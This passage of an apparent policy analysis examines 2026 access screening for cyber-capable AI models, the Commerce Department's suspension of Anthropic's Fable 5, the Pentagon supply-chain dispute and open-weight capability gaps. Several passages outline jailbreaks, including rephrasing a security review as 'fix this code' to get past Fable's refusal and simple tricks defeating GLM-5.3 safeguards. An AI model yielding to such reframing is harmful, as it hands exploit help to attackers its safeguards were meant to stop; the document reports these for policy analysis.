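A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber. It began to focus less on limiting what its models could do and more on verifying who was using them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

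By May, OpenAI's programme had three levels of access, set out in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised test attacks.

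OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The system therefore depends on GPT-5.5's refusals as well as on the identity checks. A hacker who tricks GPT-5.5 into answering could get much of the same help without showing ID. Anthropic avoided this risk with Mythos by withholding the whole model, but this also shut out nearly all defenders.

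In October 2026 Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It opened newer versions of Mythos, along with its other leading models, to anyone it approved under three tiers. The details are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
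| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Anthropic requires all applicants to prove their identity and describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier.

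Applicants also have to attest to their security measures, including strong login protection and, in the higher tiers, background checks on staff. OpenAI requires individual members of its programme to use a physical security key. These rules matter because anyone who takes over an approved account gets all the access that the screening was meant to restrict.

When deciding whether to refuse an organisation, Anthropic said it considers the risk that somebody will divert the model's abilities or that a government will compel access to them. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

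Another condition is that Anthropic can see how customers use the product, which earlier sellers could not always do. Microsoft, for example, could not look at the Israeli army's files. Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations with an existing exemption do not have to. In October Anthropic limited the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock did not yet let people review automated safety warnings.

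The second is resale. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells to clients. In the simplest kind of service, the firm's own staff use the model and give the client a finished report, so the client never sends the model a request or sees its raw answers. A security firm that follows Anthropic's terms passes on only the results, whereas DEC had to trust its resellers to say who would get a computer.

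### Biology

OpenAI has built similar programmes for biologists, whose questions about viruses can resemble those of someone planning an attack. It admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards hinder some useful research. To get fewer restrictions, an institution needs a service agreement with OpenAI, which then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. A separate programme, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks organisations about themselves and their planned work.

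In April 2026 OpenAI also launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). These programmes screen institutions, which seems sensible in biology. A university or drug company may already have a safety committee and controlled laboratories that OpenAI can ask about, whereas a person working alone usually has neither.

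### Who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. As the headline suggests, the two companies were deciding which security firms would get the best model, and with it an advantage over firms without it. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It had approved about 200, at most about 0.1 percent of them.

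Defenders outside that group could still benefit from repairs to shared software. But a small hospital may also depend on a booking system that a local contractor wrote years ago. An attacker with a similar model could examine that system for flaws, though no partner in the first group had a reason to do so.

The October tiers address part of this complaint. Independent researchers can apply for Defense access with an ordinary paid subscription. One wrote in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) that, under an earlier version of the programme, Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. A small testing firm with no accreditation can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Someone who works alone writing exploits cannot qualify for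 that tier, however skilled they are. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic has also given $4 million to open-source security groups and later announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers who would struggle to pay for a model that cost up to $125 per million tokens (word fragments).

Applicants in poorer countries face more obstacles. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, and an individual who wants its security tools must pay for a subscription and a hardware key. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan for laboratories at American universities. A laboratory in Nairobi would apparently need a business contract with OpenAI instead. Anthropic's second group of Mythos partners came from more than 15 countries, and the company said it intended to reach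 many more. Together, these rules favour applicants with money, certificates and official records that an American company can check, although none of them excludes poorer countries by name.

It is hard to say how often the companies turn away people they should have accepted. OpenAI's verification page and Anthropic's October guide give reasons for refusals but no rates of refusal, error or successful appeal, so a security researcher whom either company refuses cannot learn from them how common refusals are. GAO could at least use government records to work out how often officials objected to supercomputer sales in the 1990s.

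## When the US government decided who could use a model

Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves whom to serve, within the limits of sanctions law. That month the US government took over some of these decisions, at first by asking companies to cooperate.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a pre-release review of the most advanced models. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the National Security Agency uses a classified method to test how good a model is at hacking, then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would slow innovation, according to the Brennan Center's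 *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the tests, and it did not cover what would happen if officials still objected after 30 days. The Commerce Department intervened ten days after the order, before the testing process existed.

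### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. It had shown the model to the government in advance. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer says the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

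Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as The Next Web (2026) reports, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer visiting Chicago. Checking passports might have worked for a few thousand customers, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Some customers had also built the model into their own products, so Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of those products' users too.

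If a seller is ordered to refuse a group it cannot identify, in practice it has to refuse everybody. Transformer argues that officials knew this and used export law to take Fable off the market. That seems likely, since the official who spoke to Axios talked about keeping the model "locked down", not about keeping it from foreigners. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, so it might be able to obey a similar order without refusing everybody.

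### The security case and the return of the models

Officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing power, had apparently told them about one. If it worked widely, people Anthropic would never have approved for Mythos could get similar help from Fable. The official told Axios that Fable had to stay unavailable, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

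Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, in which the user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak that found a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

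This is a foreign-availability argument, except that the equivalent product came from another American company. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on Friday evening could have done the same work with GPT-5.5 that night. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the matter, and it was describing one demonstration, which does not establish what a skilled attacker could have done with the same trick. Anthropic also conceded that somebody would probably eventually find a jailbreak that worked on nearly everything.

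The official's argument about strengthening government systems was better. Anthropic had given much the same reason in April for limiting the first release of Mythos. But this kind of delay works best before a model is released, and only if comparable models are held back too.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable, supposedly the safer model, stayed unavailable. That made some sense, because officials could find out who was using Mythos, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to regain access to Fable the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce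 Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The department could require a licence only if letting someone use a model counted as an export. Harvard Law Review doubts that it did, for reasons that build on one another:

1. *The rule the department cited.* The letter relied partly on a control for military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. Officials did not explain in the letter how Fable served such uses, or why the order covered people from every other country too. They also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.
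2. *What counts as a release.* For a deemed export, a company has to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. BIS said in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to it. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the model's weights, design or code.
3. *How BIS treated cloud computing.* BIS had long regarded renting out a computer as a service, and someone who prompts a model is likewise getting the result of a calculation on somebody else's machine.

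The government's best reply is that if a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, which is called distillation, the technology gets out gradually even though nobody copies the weights. Anthropic itself had repeatedly warned about this.

Export law already deals with a similar risk in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into *object code*, which computers run. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, get from object code back to source code, but giving a foreigner object code is not a deemed export. Harvard Law Review argues there is no reason to treat a model's answers more strictly.

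The distillation argument is also a poor justification for this order. It might justify a limit on bulk use or a ban on rival laboratories, but a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable to summarise a contract is not copying the model. Officials acted because they feared hacking, which a user can do with only a few of the model's answers.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the question of whether anything was released, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, the department restricted entire models and did not say which answers it considered dangerous. It also couldn't rely on the 2025 classification for model weights, because BIS was not enforcing it. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials",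 which may include a model's answers.

The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees. Those who worked directly with the weights had access to the technology itself, and giving them that access was probably a release.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike it down. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable, that Fable was integral to its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. The government lifted the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block, and the case does not appear to have led to a ruling. HSF Kramer concludes that companies in Anthropic's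 position may do better to negotiate than to sue. That may be good advice for each company, but if they all follow it, the department can keep sending such letters without a court ever deciding whether they are legal.

### The approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers, which it did not name. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open the model to everyone that day and said the government had asked for the change. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI said, more mildly, that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

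The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Formally, OpenAI had agreed to a request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

The government then became involved in choosing customers for other models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners in their cybersecurity programmes. The White House, which ran this effort under the name Gold Eagle, said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources said otherwise.

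Very little is known about how a company becomes a trusted partner. The June order does not define the term, set criteria or say how long partners may keep a model to themselves. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership is highly sought after in corporate America and that confusion about who qualifies is widespread. The best clue is that the first approved users of Mythos 5 were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, much like the partners Anthropic had chosen itself in April. One law firm advised companies to approach the agencies early, which will be easier for a bank with a Washington office than for a rural hospital.

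Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned that an administration could secretly approve one party's national committee and not the other's before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did, because the list and criteria are unpublished.

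Many of these critics, including Anthropic, Transformer and the Center for American Progress, accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. They object mainly to how officials used that power, and the supercomputer controls of the 1990s support their point. Under the 1997 law, agencies that objected had to do so in writing by a fixed deadline, and auditors later published the results. Officials could use secret intelligence about a buyer without keeping the whole procedure secret.

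### The Pentagon and the two limits

In June the government ordered Anthropic to refuse customers. Four months earlier it had punished the company for putting limits on one, the Pentagon.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them do things that it did not allow ordinary customers to do, such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. It still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

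In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

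On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label the company a *supply-chain risk*, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

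Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Anthropic had no technical way to veto anything. Once it had delivered a model for use on Pentagon systems, it could not change the model, switch it off or see what anyone asked it. Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract, like the end-use promises that computer buyers made in the 1990s. The best evidence for Hegseth's accusation is a Pentagon official's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer could reasonably object to having to call a supplier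 during an operation.

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might train a future model to follow the company's own moral views without telling anyone. The Pentagon could not easily rule this out, because nobody fully understands how these models work. But the government conceded that this limited understanding made Claude no riskier than other companies' models, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

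### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A law on defence purchasing, first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, the law concerns sabotage by an "adversary" | Yes, and its motives did not matter |
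| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes, by retaliating for speech and giving no hearing beforehand | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In its own memo, the Pentagon gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the label. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close". In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos. Lin thought nobody would behave this way towards a suspected saboteur. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which would have solved its practical problem without a label.

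The appeals court in Washington, which in April had refused to suspend the label during the case, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a lawyer for the technology trade association, explains how the judges read the 2018 law. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. They therefore considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

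On this reading, the ability to refuse a customer is itself the risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that a contractor would now count as a danger merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms the Pentagon found too restrictive. She thought Congress was concerned with deception, whereas Anthropic had put its limits in writing and argued for them openly.

The majority had a reasonable worry. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An army needs to know that the products it depends on will do their job. Israel had the same concern, but it negotiated a contract in which Amazon and Google promised not to cut it off. The Pentagon could have bought from a company that accepted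 its terms, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that there were many other vendors.

In 2020 the State Department advised American companies to use contract terms to keep foreign governments from misusing surveillance technology. Under the ruling, a company that asks its own government for similar terms risks being excluded from military work and perhaps losing customers who want to keep their own Pentagon contracts. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after it received the label.

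In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

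## What carries over from machines and cloud services to AI models

In 1975 IBM agreed to keep engineers beside a single Soviet computer for three years. An AI company can watch its customers more closely because it receives every request they make, but it may have hundreds of millions of customers and know almost nothing about most of them. Differences like these determine whether an old screening method suits AI models.

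| Case | Who checked | What they checked | Who stood between seller and user | Could the seller see the use? | Could the seller withdraw the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers for the Soviet bloc | Officials, then the sellers' engineers | End use, and logs of the largest machines | Resellers and front companies, in the diversions | Mostly, at supervised sites | Slowly, by withholding parts |
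| Computers and cameras in South Africa | Sellers, under government rules | Which agency was buying | Distributors and other agencies | Rarely | Slowly, by withholding parts or film |
| Supercomputers in the 1990s | Sellers, joined by officials in 1998 | Whether the buyer was military | Resellers | No | No |
| Encryption | Officials, vendors and certificate issuers | Location, later line of business | Dealers, and anyone who made a copy | No | No |
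| Telecom and network equipment | Sellers, and Ukraine for Starlink | Embargoes, later human rights risks | Distributors | Sometimes | Starlink could, others could only end support |
| Cloud and online services | Software, occasionally managers | Names and addresses, occasionally conduct | Resellers | How much, seldom what for | Yes, at once |
| Rented computing power | Chip exporters, data centres and officials | Headquarters and ownership | Server builders, resellers and data centres | Data centres could see how much | Data centres could, chip sellers could not |
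| AI companies' own screening | AI companies and ID-checking firms | Identity, ownership, type of work | Resellers of accounts | Yes, for hosted models | Yes, except answers already given |
| Government control of AI models | The Commerce Department and the White House | Nationality, then unpublished criteria | AI companies, and firms that built on their models | Yes, except on the Pentagon's systems | Yes, except on the Pentagon's systems |

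Most screeners cared about what a customer would do with the product, but they usually checked names, countries and owners because a clerk or a program can do that cheaply. The number of customers explains much of this choice. In the late 1990s, American agencies reviewed 938 planned supercomputer exports in about fourteen months. At that pace, they would need more than 100,000 years to review a hundred million chatbot users. AI providers can therefore individually review only the small group of customers who want the most dangerous capabilities.

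Every row of the table includes intermediaries. Most of them, from DEC's resellers to the networks that sold Claude accounts, made more money if the seller knew less about the end customer.

Sellers could generally see how a product was used, and withdraw it, as long as it stayed on their own equipment. Anthropic can monitor Claude's ordinary users and cut them off, but it could not monitor or cut off the Pentagon, which used Claude on equipment Anthropic didn't control.

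### Models that stay with the provider

When American officials tolerated the diversion of up to a quarter of a Soviet computer's capacity, they assumed that serious misuse takes a lot of machine time. Hacking with an AI model takes very little. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The longest run it allowed cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A provider that looked only for unusually heavy use would miss a customer who spent that amount.

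A provider that reads its customers' requests still has to interpret them. Someone who asks a model to find and fix flaws in a piece of code may have written the code or may be planning to attack it. The old identity checks are therefore still useful even when the provider can see everything the customer types.

Those checks are easier to defeat than they used to be. Richard Mueller's front company had to pay for each VAX and have it delivered somewhere, but an operator who loses one false AI account can open another in minutes. If an identity check added $50 to the cost of a false account, a network of 25,000 accounts would cost an extra $1.25 million. That might deter a criminal gang, but probably not a large company that wants to copy a leading model.

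The power to cut customers off also carries over only in part, because customers keep the answers they have already received. Distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers) takes millions of answers, so a provider that closes a company's accounts halfway through still withholds much of what the company needs. But a hacker may need only one working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and a suspension the next morning would come too late. To prevent hacking, a provider therefore has to rely much more on checking customers before giving them access and on refusing the request itself.

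### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. After releasing it, the maker cannot monitor or ban its users, improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded, or recall the model. In this respect it resembles published encryption software such as PGP.

Unlike PGP, which ran on an ordinary personal computer, the best open-weight models need expensive chips. But small users can rent what they need, so this doesn't give chip controls or cloud companies a way to stop misuse. AISI estimated that the same long hacking run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, at the developers' advertised prices. Chip controls may still slow down a company that wants to train a new model or serve millions of people.

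AI models also differ from encryption in a way that strengthens the case for refusing customers. A foreigner who had a good 128-bit cipher gained little from a better one, because the first already kept messages secure. A stronger AI model, however, can find flaws that a weaker one misses. Withholding a new model may therefore still matter even if everyone can download one from a few months earlier, as long as the new model can do something dangerous that the older one cannot.

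### Three positions on refusing AI customers

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thinks export controls on AI models harm defenders "while doing nothing to impede attackers". She had read the research on Fable's safeguards that apparently led to the order of 12 June. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day, so removing the ability would make the model worse at defence.

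Moussouris had seen a similar problem before, as one of the American experts who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement's rules. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. The experts spent years winning exemptions for them. Weeraman (2026) says in *Because We Can* that the encryption rules bound only American vendors and their overseas customers, because strong encryption was already available abroad.

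This position is persuasive against the June order, which refused both a Canadian lawyer and a Russian hacker, but it is much weaker against screening in general. Moussouris herself asked the government to restore access for defenders in Project Glasswing, which was an allowlist. Weeraman's account of the 1990s also leaves out the many foreigners who never looked for anything better than export-grade encryption.

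The Atlantic Council wants to keep export controls on AI but thinks that lists of countries and companies are too static, because a firm can change its name or open a subsidiary faster than officials can update a list. It bases this on Mythical Beasts, its study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which found vendors *jurisdiction-hopping*, or setting up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid one country's rules. When Israeli export controls restricted the spyware maker QuaDream, for example, it set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers. Investors similarly moved money across borders, which made ownership hard to trace. But founders and employees tended to turn up again at new companies, so the council recommends tracking them along with owners, resellers and investors.

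Tracking people could have helped with Megaspeed, most of whose directors were in China, and it would help an AI company examine a new subsidiary in Singapore. It would help less against someone who buys AI answers through thousands of false accounts, because that buyer doesn't need well-known employees. Spyware vendors are sellers, so they need skilled engineers and a reputation with their customers, and they can't easily replace either. Tracking also risks punishing an engineer who once worked for a listed company and has since left.

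The council adds that controls that bind only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will achieve little, and that the United States needs its allies to join in. This is probably right, but the allies' cooperation would be hard to arrange. ChinaTalk notes that even in CoCom, the United States was the only one of the 17 members that controlled the resale of its exports to third countries.

Egan and Heim defend KYC checks on the largest users of computing power as precise, easy to reverse and possible without reading anyone's data. In 2023 they suggested starting the checks at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have affected only a handful of developers. Such customers would already have given their banks most of the information the checks require. How a customer's chips are networked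 also gives some indication of whether the customer is training a model or running one.

The history of banking rules gives some reasons for caution. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported, a practice called *structuring*. By 2022, financial firms in the United States were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to fight financial crime.

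Most of that cost comes from checking ordinary customers, which Egan and Heim want to avoid. A thorough check that costs $10,000 would add 0.02 percent to the cost of a $50 million training run, but even a $10 check would be expensive for someone paying $20 a month. Foreign governments may object more than the customers do. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance". An ally that fears the US government could order its access cut off has a reason to support its own cloud companies, which may check customers less.

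The case for these checks is strong where misuse requires a lot of computing, as training a frontier model does, but it doesn't extend to misuse that needs little, like that of the $85 hacker. Distillation falls in between. It takes millions of requests, but a customer can split them across many accounts, a form of structuring, as with the 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. A provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together before it can recognise a large user.

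### How far behind the open-weight models are

All these arguments depend on what a refused customer can get elsewhere. In the 1990s, Stanford researchers and government auditors had very little data when they argued about this for supercomputers, but the evidence for AI models is much better.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a combined set of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. American law can do little about this, since the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

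The gap in hacking is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI used different tests, so the two results don't show whether the gap is now growing or shrinking.

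In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already settled the question of restricting access. That claim was a few months early, because the best open-weight model AISI had tested by then, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models from November and February, before Mythos Preview's large jump in hacking ability. GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it too could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting this about a competitor, but a US government assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

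Moussouris was therefore right that such models would arrive within months. Restricting Mythos may still have impeded attackers, because during those months they had no open-weight model as good.

### What a few months can buy

The government published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, so the model was available by then at the latest. How long a head start a defender got depended on when Anthropic let it use Mythos:

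| Defender | Access to Mythos from | Maximum head start |
|---|---|---|
| First partners | 7 April | 163 days |
| Second group of partners | 2 June | 107 days |
| Those first approved under the October tiers | October | None |

Some of the last group could have used another closed model in the meantime, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the table shows how slow approvals use up the time that refusals are meant to gain. Delaying attackers helps only the defenders whom the provider approves before attackers can download an equivalent model, and the people who use those defenders' software.

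Having the model is also only the beginning of the work. Suppose a software company waits 14 days for approval, then takes 30 days to find a serious flaw and 30 to repair it, and its customers take another 30 to install the update:

14 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 104 days

If an open-weight equivalent arrives after 180 days, the company finishes 76 days before it does. If the equivalent arrives after 93 days, the overall gap, attackers get it 11 days before the customers are safe. Raschka counts the gap from the model's public release, so the company could gain time if the AI provider gave it the model before then. With 30 days of early access, the company would finish 19 days before the equivalent arrived, instead of 11 days after.

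This company has only one flaw to fix, whereas Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000. To fix that many by 17 September, maintainers would have had to fix about 61 a day from the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A browser maker with its own security team can fix its share in a few months, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years mostly can't, and another month or two would help it little.

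Sometimes the delay achieves nothing because the attacker doesn't need the best model. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads the code can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already done the hardest part by finding the flaws. If a restricted model helps defenders publish many more fixes, and users install them no faster than before, attackers with weaker models may benefit for a while.

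Defenders can also be short of staff. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that so many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that some called it "Black October". He cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. But an overworked team can't do much with a longer warning unless it can also hire.

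A delay helps least when defenders cannot fix the weakness in the meantime. Software makers can release an update in days, but a few months is a short time to develop a vaccine. Egan and Heim also pointed out in 2023 that some specialised models raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing much computing power. Refusing someone a frontier model achieves little if one of these specialised models is enough for their purpose.

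The gap partly depends on screening. If Chinese companies are catching up by copying American models' answers or renting American chips, as Anthropic and some US officials believe, keeping them out would give every defender more time. Outsiders can't say how much more, because they don't know how far behind Kimi or GLM would be without that help.
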